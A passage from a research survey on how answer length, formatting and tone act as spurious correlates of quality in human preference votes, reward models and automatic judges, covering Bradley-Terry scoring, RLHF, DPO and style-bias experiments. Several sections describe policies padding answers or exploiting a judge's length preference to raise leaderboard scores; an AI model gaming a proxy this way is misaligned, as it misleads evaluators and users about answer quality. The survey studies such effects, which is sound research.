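# Length and style as spurious correlates of quality in human preference data

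## Preference data, proxies and spurious correlates

To produce human preference data, a person reads two answers that language models wrote to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use these choices to train and rank models. The choices depend partly on quality, meaning what the data are supposed to measure, such as correctness and usefulness. They also correlate with features that a simple program can count, such as words, headings, bold phrases and bullet points. A countable feature is a correlate if it predicts choices or quality in a given set of answers. It is a spurious correlate if it does so without itself making an answer better.

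In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve variants of answers to 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and edited them by hand where the intended flaws were missing. One variant was correct and about 50 words long. Another was about 100 words long and contained one small mistake, such as a wrong number or an invented name. Crowd workers, a small panel of experts and two language models then compared the variants in pairs. The long, slightly wrong answers received higher Elo ratings than the short, correct ones from crowd workers (1074 vs. 970), experts (1137 vs. 1029) and GPT-4 (1415 vs. 1096).

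Wu and Aji also rated long answers without any error, so the effects of errors and short length can be measured separately. A minor error lowered a long answer's score by 17 points with the crowd and 67 with GPT-4. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points with the crowd and 386 with GPT-4. These larger drops don't reflect brevity alone, because a 50-word answer may leave out something the reader wanted, and the model judges were prompted to consider the level of detail.

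Formatting did not vary in that experiment. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the public voting site Chatbot Arena, included it in a comparison of two imaginary models. Model A is accurate and terse, while model B is less accurate but writes long, flowery answers with attractive headings and lists. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, claims to have found a real case on the site where a false but well-formatted answer beat a correct one in plain prose. The company has a commercial interest in the claim, and one pair is poor evidence of how often this happens.

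### From votes to scores

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a person or a model preferred. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes a site of the same name where a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes.

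To turn votes into a ranking, the operators fit a Bradley-Terry model. It gives every competitor a score s and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the logistic function of the gap. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 0.6 gives 1 / (1 + 0.549), or about 65%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Elo ratings follow the same curve in different units, with 400 points equal to a gap of about 2.3. The crowd's 104-point margin in the stress example is therefore a gap of 0.6, so a long answer with a minor error should win about 65% of comparisons with a short correct one, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4's margin of 319 points implies 86%.

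The same formula can train a reward model, which gives a number r(x, y) to any answer y to a prompt x, including answers on which nobody has voted. Developers often start from a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole to reduce the following loss over all preference pairs, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023):

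loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the logistic function, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. The formula has no term for correctness, so the model can reduce the loss by using any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, whether or not the voters had good reason to favour it.

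An automatic judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade answers in place of a human voter. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examines the AlpacaEval benchmark, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model. The model's win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo assigns to the model's answer being better. Newer models are also used as judges. For instance, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 alongside practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work. Win rates, Arena scores and the outputs of reward models are all proxies, measurable scores that people use in place of quality.

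### Optimising a score

Selecting answers or models for a high proxy score puts optimisation pressure on them. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it gives a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference policy is the model before optimisation. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over answers the trained policy produces.

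The simplest method, best-of-n, changes no weights. The developer samples n answers from the reference policy, scores them with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n raises the score but also moves the output further from the reference policy. Researchers commonly estimate this shift, measured as KL divergence, with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for four samples and 3.17 for 64. However, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is unbounded.

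Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy's weights. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues say this KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. When β is small, a mild preference in the reward model can become a near-certainty in the policy. If two drafts are equally likely under the reference policy and the reward model scores the longer one 0.6 higher, the optimal policy produces the longer draft 1.8 times as often as the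 shorter with β = 1, and about 400 times as often with β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to that objective so that the reward of an answer equals β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the trained policy and π_ref the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels and the policy itself can replace the reward model in the loss. Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training. But developers have no separate reward model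 to inspect or correct, and if the preferred answers in the pairs are longer, the policy trains on that difference directly.

### Votes, scores and quality

The statement that "length correlates with preference" can mean that length correlates with the human vote, with the proxy's score, or with quality. Discussions often conflate these three relations, but each can change while the other two stay the same.

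The relation between length and preference can depend on who votes, even when the answers are the same. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compared the reasons experts gave for their choices with those of crowd workers who had judged answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using web pages. The experts named completeness as decisive twice as often as the crowd workers, who tended to favour short, direct answers even where these might be incomplete. The comparison used 50 written justifications from each group, so it is better evidence that the groups' tastes differ than of how much they differ.

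A developer can change how length relates to the score by replacing the judge or retraining the reward model, without altering any human votes. Dubois and colleagues made this kind of change when they corrected AlpacaEval for length.

The relationship between length and quality depends on the answers being compared. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate"), and in 99.3% of the comparisons the longer text was the one meant to be better. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that factual precision, the share of an answer's factual statements that are true, falls as answers grow longer. Its preferred explanation is that a model exhausts its more reliable knowledge and adds more speculative claims. The two results are compatible because a longer text can be more thorough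 and still contain a larger proportion of errors, and because the models wrote under different instructions.

Suppose a developer trains a policy to pad its answers. Voters and judges may still prefer longer answers as much as before, and votes and scores will keep rising with length even though the extra words no longer add substance. Checking only whether the judge still agrees with the voters would not reveal the problem.

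### Confounder or mediator

Whether length deserves criticism as a spurious correlate depends on why it correlates with votes. A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate, even if neither affects the other. The difficulty of a question can confound length and quality, because a hard question calls for a longer answer and may also draw a more careful and better one. Length is then a sign of difficulty, and it predicts quality without producing it. Length can itself be a confounder when estimating how much errors reduce votes, because a longer answer has more room for errors and may also attract votes for its length alone. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounder in its causal diagram of reward modelling, where it distorts what the model learns about people's true preferences.

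A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. If adding detail makes an answer longer, and the answer wins the vote because it is longer, then length mediates the effect of detail on the vote. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator in AlpacaEval. In their account, a model affects the judge's verdict directly, through the quality of its response, and indirectly, through features such as length.

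Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that length affects the verdict through the amount of information in the answer. They asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers and also used it as the judge. The win rate rose with the level of detail. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%, so the judge was not simply counting words. This result does not show that the extra information was useful, because Hu and colleagues measured information as conditional entropy, a statistical quantity that does not account for a reader's needs.

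A raw correlation cannot settle which of these accounts is right. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use a contrived example to show how far it can mislead. They added typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then tested whether the first letter affects a reward model's score. One such review scored −7.6. When a language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But when the language model rewrote the new text to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference. The method compares the two rewritten texts, so the effect of the unintended typo fixes cancels out.

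When Reber and colleagues applied their rewriting method to several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the simple difference in average scores between longer and shorter responses. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of the simpler comparison. This seriously challenges loose claims about length. However, the method relies on accidental changes cancelling out, which requires that they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and it is hard to lengthen a text while changing nothing else.

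The same problem arises with human voters. After their main study, Yang and colleagues brought lawyers back to 300 pairs they had already judged. They kept the excellent text unchanged and regenerated the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers' preference for the excellent text fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 13 of the original 20 percentage points above chance, and other differences account for the remaining 7. Yang and colleagues decline to call the 13 points a bias. The new texts may have contained more useful analysis, and regenerating them to a word count may have changed them in other ways. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the effect of length from reward models, but leaves open whether human preferences are independent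 of length, since people often favour detail and detail takes words. If they are right to favour it, a correction that removes everything associated with length will also remove some quality.

### The hypothesis

Dubois and colleagues call length a spurious correlate, a confounder and a mediator within a few pages. This loose terminology matters less for their prediction about length. They write that a confounder such as length predicts human preferences at first but "could become less predictive as model builders explicitly begin to optimize against the metric". This idea is close to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

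AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because people in the data they had analysed also preferred longer answers. Dubois and colleagues report that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the AI judge's preference for length more than human voters would probably have allowed.

As worded, the hypothesis is about length and human votes, and it could come true in two ways. If every developer lengthens its answers, the two answers in a pair will be about equally long, and length will predict little about the vote even if voters like it as much as ever. Or the added length may become padding, and voters may stop rewarding it. The claim that quality falls is separate, because voters could keep rewarding padding indefinitely. The following sections test both claims against evidence from votes, reward models, training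 runs and leaderboards.

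## Why people vote for longer and more formatted answers

Length is strongly associated with winning in records of votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company ranks models using votes from its own chat application. Registered users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison. Those who accept see two answers to their latest message side by side, one from the model they were using and one from another model, with both names hidden. They pick one answer or call a tie by choosing "both good" or "both bad". An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, while an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The two figures add up to less than 100% because of ties.

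Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load and the answer with more Markdown, the notation that chat applications turn into headings, lists and bold text. Scale AI estimated these tendencies with a regression on length, formatting, loading time and the identity of the models.

These results are observational, since nobody changed the length of an answer to test the effect on votes. The 20% and 67% are raw win rates, so they partly reflect which models write at length. For instance, Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led the ranking before any adjustment for style. When two answers differ by 1,500 words, the shorter one may also have refused the request or missed part of it.

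Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found much smaller associations in *What Wins a Vote?*, which accounts for differences between models. They used votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government runs. They gave each of 116 models its own score, so a feature can't appear to win votes merely because strong models use it often. They also reconstructed the text that was visible at the moment of each vote and left out anything the models wrote later. Across 127,092 votes, a difference of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, and the same difference in bold text with 11.0% higher odds. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52% for length and 53% for bold text.

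These estimates are smaller partly because one standard deviation is a more ordinary difference than 2,000 tokens, and partly because Zilinskas and colleagues estimated all the features together. Longer answers contain more headings, lists and bold text, so estimating the features together divides their shared effect on votes among them. When the researchers included headings as the only style feature, a one-standard-deviation increase went with 22.3% higher odds of winning a vote, but this fell to 9.1% when they added the other kinds of formatting. Variety of vocabulary was a stronger predictor than length, with 16.8% higher odds per standard deviation.

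Tone also predicts votes. In 2025 Arena, the organisation behind the Chatbot Arena site, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers, meaning enthusiastic and highly encouraging ones, beat neutral answers 64% of the time and negative answers 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, so friendliness doesn't explain the whole pattern. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them and voted for it when it did. It also warns that the analysis is observational and that answers with a positive tone may be better in other ways. A refusal, for example, will often sound neutral or negative but lose for a reason other than its tone.

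### Experiments that change the style

Ideally, a researcher would separate style from substance by showing voters two answers that have the same content but differ in one feature of presentation. Existing experiments hold content fixed only approximately.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* describes an early experiment that varied tone through hidden instructions. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides with instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, or no instruction about tone. Crowd workers then marked errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

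The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers excluded refusals from the comparison.

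Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, but complexity made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowd reported. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The direction of this relationship is unclear, since people may find an answer more assertive because they already think it is good.

Wu and Aji compared twelve variants of each answer that differed in length and errors, including major errors. Crowd workers rated long answers with about three major errors above short answers with none, at 1025 against 970 Elo points. One of these long answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Experts rated the short answers higher, at 1029 against 892. Based on these ratings, crowd workers would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one 58% of the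 time and experts 31%, counting a tie as half a win. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so their ratings are less certain.

In another round, Wu and Aji asked for separate votes on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Neither the long correct answers nor the short correct ones contained deliberate errors, but crowd workers rated the long ones 93 points higher for accuracy, and experts rated them 140 points higher. Some voters may have counted completeness as accuracy, or they may have taken length as a sign that an answer was right.

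*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a more careful design to study vagueness. One prompt asks a language model to rewrite an answer so that it touches on many aspects of the topic without much detail. Another asks for a concrete version that goes deeper into the most relevant aspect and is about as long as the vague one. Comparing the two separates vagueness from length, which simply asking for more detail would not do. The two versions still differ in content, because a concrete text has to contain specifics. The experiment in which Yang and colleagues lengthened the weaker of two legal texts has a similar limitation.

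### Candidate causes

The simplest explanation for votes that ignore errors is that voters have limited time and expertise. A reader sees headings and length at once, but checking a claim takes effort. Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait at least 20 seconds before voting, while their experts took about two minutes per pair. The annotators for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* agreed much more about whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it contained a factual error (0.64). Refusals also lowered the overall score much more than factual errors did.

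Expertise seems to make people less tolerant of errors without removing their preference for longer answers. Wu and Aji's experts rated the long correct answers 133 points above the short correct ones, close to the crowd's margin of 121. Across all pairs, however, the experts chose the longer text less often than the other judges did. Showdown's users also favoured longer answers, although Scale AI estimated from their résumés that 89% had been to college.

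Tone may influence votes by creating a general impression that affects specific judgements. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports an attention check in which annotators were sometimes shown an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of an answer and then judge its details accordingly. A confident or friendly tone could create a favourable first impression in the same way. A less worrying explanation for the Arena figures is that people enjoy friendly conversation and vote for it.

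People may also take length as a sign of effort. The most direct hint is the association between longer loading times and users' preferences, since few users would want to wait for its own sake. Scale AI speculates that users subconsciously connect a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but it did not test this idea and says that factors missing from its regression could explain the association. For instance, a slower answer may come from a model that did more hidden reasoning on that question, which would make the wait a real but weak sign of quality. When Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. An experiment could test the idea by randomly delaying one of two otherwise equal answers.

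Formatting could win votes because it makes an answer easier to read. Headings help readers find the part they need, and numbered steps are easier to follow than a paragraph of instructions. The French votes offer only mixed support for this explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues also tested three readability measures based on the length of words and sentences. Two had no significant association with votes, and the researchers give little weight to the third because it overlaps with the others. These measures don't capture how easy an answer is to navigate, so readers may still value formatting for that reason, or they may simply find it attractive.

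The association between bold text and votes was also much weaker in conversations with several turns, while the association for varied vocabulary barely changed. Perhaps bold text matters more to people who vote at first glance. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so those who voted late may have differed in what they asked or how closely they read.

The remaining possible explanation is that longer answers usually say more, and people vote for the added information. In Wu and Aji's separate vote on helpfulness, experts rated the long correct answers 229 points above the short ones, a gap that is hard to attribute to a failure to check facts.

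### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues try to separate the value of information from other reasons for preferring an answer. They define a model's win rate as the share of instructions on which an annotator prefers its answer to the baseline's:

win rate = average over x of 1[ Q(z_m | x) > Q(z_b | x) ]

Here x is an instruction, z_m is the answer of the model under test, and z_b is the baseline's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues call Q "quality" but define it by what the annotator prefers, so here it stands for the annotator's judgement.

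They then assume that Q depends on two components. Desirability is the probability that the annotator would accept the answer. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. To measure it, they turn instructions and answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculate

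H(Z | X) = H(X, Z) − H(X)

where H is an entropy that rises as the embeddings become more varied. The difference is the variety that the answers Z add to that of the instructions X.

To test desirability alone, they asked GPT-4 for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or padded with loosely related detail, and regenerated these until their information mass was within 0.005 of that of GPT-4's ordinary answers. When GPT-4 judged them against the ordinary answers, every flawed type won well under half the time, while answers written to be relevant or logical won more than half. Length therefore raises an answer's win rate with this judge mainly when it adds acceptable information, which fits the earlier finding that pasting the same answer three times lowers its win rate.

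Hu and colleagues give no formula for how the two components of their decomposition combine, so the decomposition doesn't show how much each contributes to a win. Desirability is also probably not independent of length. If an answer to a request for instructions leaves out a necessary step, the omission makes it both shorter and less acceptable.

Hu and colleagues' second contribution is AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length. AlpacaEval's baseline answers average roughly 370 words, whatever the length of the answer under test. For AdapAlpaca, the researchers had GPT-4 write five sets of baseline answers, one for each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words, and compared each answer with a baseline from the same band. They also recruited 25 people who worked in technology or research to vote on three kinds of GPT-4 answer, with five people judging each pair. The first kind was concise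 (about 112 words), the second was detailed (about 488 words), and the third followed a "Quality Enhancement" prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logical order.

| GPT-4 answers | Human win rate, usual baseline | Human win rate, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching the lengths moved all three win rates a little under halfway to 50%. The detailed answers went from 11.6 points above 50% to 6.0 points above, and the concise answers went from 39.2 points below to 20.4 points below.

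The experiment by Hu and colleagues supports the conclusion that people's preference for detailed answers depends substantially on the difference in length but doesn't disappear when the lengths are similar. It doesn't show that about half of the preference was bias. A baseline of under 200 words contains less information than one of 370 words, so matching lengths removes the benefit of useful detail together with any unjustified benefit of length. The remaining preference may also still depend on length, because the bands are wide enough that a concise answer of 112 words could face a baseline of 190. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that making an answer fit a word limit may also distort its content.

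People don't always prefer longer answers. For an AlpacaEval question about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer with more than 575 words of deliberation, while human voters chose a much shorter one. Hu and colleagues present this as a case where the question was too simple to justify the length.

### Is the preference an error?

Researchers who study the same kind of votes disagree about this. Scale AI treats length, formatting and loading time as confounders that obscure a model's "core capabilities", and attributes part of the success of wordy models to user bias. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that adjusting for length may remove some real quality. When they compared their adjusted rankings with external benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjustment made the rankings better measures of capability. This is some evidence against the idea that style mostly adds noise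 to capability rankings, though benchmarks miss much of what people want from a chatbot.

There is a good case for counting presentation as part of quality, because people ask questions to read and use the answers. If two answers contain the same correct instructions, the one with clear steps is better for someone who has to follow them. The case for counting useful detail is even stronger, because detail can supply a reason or a warning that the reader would otherwise have to ask for. Hu and colleagues built a benchmark to remove the effect of length, but they accept that a long answer can serve its readers well and object only to length that adds nothing meaningful.

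Whether formatting should count also depends on what the vote is for. Scale AI noticed that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned text without Markdown, and believes this lowered their rankings. It could have instructed the models to use Markdown but chose to show their raw output. The missing formatting was a real drawback for a person choosing which of those answers to read, but it matters little to a developer who wants to know which model reasons better, because a line of instructions might fix it.

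A preference for fuller or clearer answers reflects what the reader wants, and it isn't mistaken just because a program can count the features involved. But voters can be wrong when they treat length, confidence or a long wait as evidence that an answer is correct. One test is whether they would change their minds after checking the facts. The crowd workers who overlooked errors in assertive answers probably would, and so would many of those who preferred a long answer with major errors to a short, correct one. The experts who found a long correct answer more helpful than a short correct one had no planted errors to overlook, so there is much less reason to call their preference a mistake.

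The same distinction applies to tone. Someone who asks to be encouraged or teased has good reason to reward an answer in that tone. But a confident answer may also please someone who wants to know whether a medicine is safe, and they are worse off if the confidence keeps them from noticing an error. Most preference pairs record only which answer won, so a developer who trains on them can't tell whether the voter had good reason to reward the tone or just enjoyed it.

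## How reward models and automatic judges learn length and style

The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for correctness, so a reward model can give weight to any feature that is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Suppose that 20 pairs each contain one correct and one incorrect answer, one longer than the other.

| Answer that won the vote | Number of pairs | Does "pick the longer answer" predict the vote? | Does "pick the correct answer" predict the vote? |
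|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and correct | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Shorter and correct | 3 | No | Yes |
| Longer and incorrect | 2 | Yes | No |
| Shorter and incorrect | 1 | No | No |

The length rule predicts 16 of the 20 votes and the correctness rule predicts 17. The two rules make the same choice in 15 pairs, so only the other five, in which the correct answer is shorter, can provide evidence for one rule over the other.

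A simple reward model might give an answer some points for being correct and some for being longer. With no points for either, the average Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69. Scoring length alone can lower the loss to 0.50, scoring correctness alone to 0.42, and scoring both to 0.35. The best fit gives 1.52 points for correctness and 1.12 for length. Given two correct answers, the model would give the longer one a 75% chance of winning, even though the training data contain no such pair.

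The 1.12 points could reflect a preference for length itself or for the detail that came with it, because a model with only these two features would credit length in both cases. A real reward model can represent many more features, but some are much easier to learn than others. Length is easy to measure, while checking correctness may require solving the problem. A model that can't solve it can still reduce the loss considerably by using length. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on an easy feature that works on the training data instead of the harder one its developers intended.

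### More data and larger models

If this account is right, a reward model should learn length early and harder features later. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed roughly this order in *WorldPM*. They collected about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and treated the answer with more net upvotes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tested them on pairs held back from training.

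Very early in training, the model correctly ordered 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. A rule that always picked the longer answer would score 100% and 0%, so the model was already using other features too. With more training, the first figure stayed roughly level, while the second rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of training pairs. Wang and colleagues explain that the model first fits the majority of pairs, then has to find features that also account for the exceptions.

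Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's choices correlated with which answer was longer and which had more Markdown. Both correlations were higher than those for human votes, which they interpret as over-reliance on style. However, the model's correlations would be somewhat higher even if its probabilities were accurate. If longer answers win 60% of otherwise similar pairs, a model that picks the more likely winner will always pick the longer answer. Both correlations also tended to fall as the data and the models grew, which is more informative because it means the larger models were making more use of other features.

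Some evidence supports the hope that scale will remove reward models' bias toward length and style. In three tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as ones with inserted factual errors or ones that were well written but off topic, the loss fell steadily with more training data at every model size. When the reward models picked the best of 256 answers, their picks became shorter as training went on, and the largest model picked shorter answers than a medium-sized one.

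But scale can help only with the part of the problem caused by a model's failure to recognise substance. If voters reward length, a larger model will learn that preference more accurately. More training data did not reduce test loss on Chatbot Arena votes or GPT-4 verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspected that differing style preferences were the cause, since their models had come to favour length less than the voters and GPT-4 did. After they adjusted for length and Markdown, the largest model did better than the medium-sized one on the Arena votes, but more training data still did not help.

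Increasing model size alone may also do little to reduce length bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* trained two ordinary reward models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on about 30,000 pairs from a dataset released by Anthropic. Both reached about 80% accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was preferred and 59% where the shorter one was. These figures are close to WorldPM's at the very start of its training. With so few training pairs, the larger model was no more accurate than the smaller one when the shorter answer was preferred.

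Developers also tend to fine-tune a general reward model on a smaller set of preferences, and this can undo some of the gains. The WorldPM models identified answers with inserted factual errors about 90% of the time. After fine-tuning on roughly 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, the largest model scored 79%. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features.

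### The shape of the length reward

*Bias Fitting* tested whether length bias is a fixed bonus per word by training a small second network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The network could not predict the score exactly, because the score also depends on what the answer says, but the fitted curve shows how scores tend to vary with length.

Below 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, reward rose almost linearly with length. Between 100 and 200 tokens, it rose overall, but more slowly and with some fluctuations. Above 200 tokens, the researchers could not distinguish the relationship from noise.

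Part of the rise may reflect real improvement, since lengthening a 20-word answer to 60 words may improve it more than lengthening a 200-word answer to 240. The erratic part may also reflect a shortage of long answers. When the same reward model picked the best of eight answers, its picks averaged only 170 tokens, so anything over 200 was fairly long for this experiment. Current chatbots often write several times as much, so the thresholds of 100 and 200 tokens probably don't apply to them. Still, because the rise flattens, a correction that subtracts the same amount for every word would be too weak for short answers or too strong for long ones.

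### Bold text, lists, links and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked for similar preferences about formatting. For each feature, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs by removing it from answers, then had judges and reward models compare the two versions. A model with no preference about the feature would choose the original about half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

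| Judge or reward model | Bold text | Lists | Links | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, a language model trained to judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 55.0% |

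All four favoured bold text, but they disagreed about links and emojis. Zhang and colleagues also examined FsfairX's training data, where 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of rejected ones contained bold text. Emojis were slightly more common in rejected answers, at 0.6% against 0.5%. These small differences are in the same direction as the model's strong preferences for bold text and against emojis.

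The win rates measure how consistently a model prefers a feature, not how strongly. The two texts in each pair have the same wording, so a bonus of 0.01 points for bold text would win every comparison, but it would almost never matter between answers with different content. Zhang and colleagues found cases where bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content, but a few cases don't show how common this is. Some of the preferences may also be reasonable, since removing a link can deprive the reader of a source.

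In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data a reward model needs to acquire such a preference. They took pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and labelled the formatted one as preferred. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when list pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs) and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. When bold-text pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the rate at which the model chose the bold version rose from 57.5% to 88%.

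So little data was enough partly because of the experiment's design. In each added pair, format was the only feature that could explain the label, and the researchers had deleted all the pairs in which a plain answer might have beaten a formatted one. Ordinary preference data contain many such exceptions, and in WorldPM these exceptions reduced the model's reliance on length. The experiment is better evidence about rare features, for which a dataset may contain few exceptions. It also suggests that deleting a feature from the data doesn't guarantee that a reward model will ignore it, since this one still scored bold text slightly higher.

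A developer can use an automatic judge without training it on any preference pairs. The judge's preferences then come from the language model's earlier training and from the instructions in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-4 Turbo's preferences without tracing their origin, but there is some evidence that instructions matter. Format differences between preferred and rejected answers were smaller in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, than in AlpacaEval, where it gave one overall verdict. For example, bold text appeared in 43% of preferred answers and 17% of rejected ones in AlpacaEval, compared with 3.2% and 2.6% in UltraFeedback. This comparison is loose because different models wrote the answers in the two datasets.

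In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues used two benchmarks with automatic judges to score the answers their reward models picked. AlpacaEval prompts its judge to choose the best output from a human perspective, and its scores closely followed length. Arena-Hard prompts its judge to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers and to reason before giving a verdict. Arena-Hard scores kept improving until the reward model had trained on about 10 million pairs. For the largest model, AlpacaEval scores peaked at 0.6 million pairs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to that judge's preference for long answers.

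### Wrong answers against longer correct ones

Most of these tests do not show whether a preference for length does any harm. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined this in *One Bias After Another* using primary-school maths problems, where a solution can be made longer while its answer stays correct. They had a language model solve each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Five reward models compared the incorrect solution with each of the two correct ones. If length had no effect, a reward model would choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

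All five models showed a significant difference, but its direction varied. An older reward model from 2023, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long, but chose the correct solution much more often when it was the long one. The model was mostly responding to length and would presumably have favoured a long incorrect solution too, though Fein and colleagues did not test that case.

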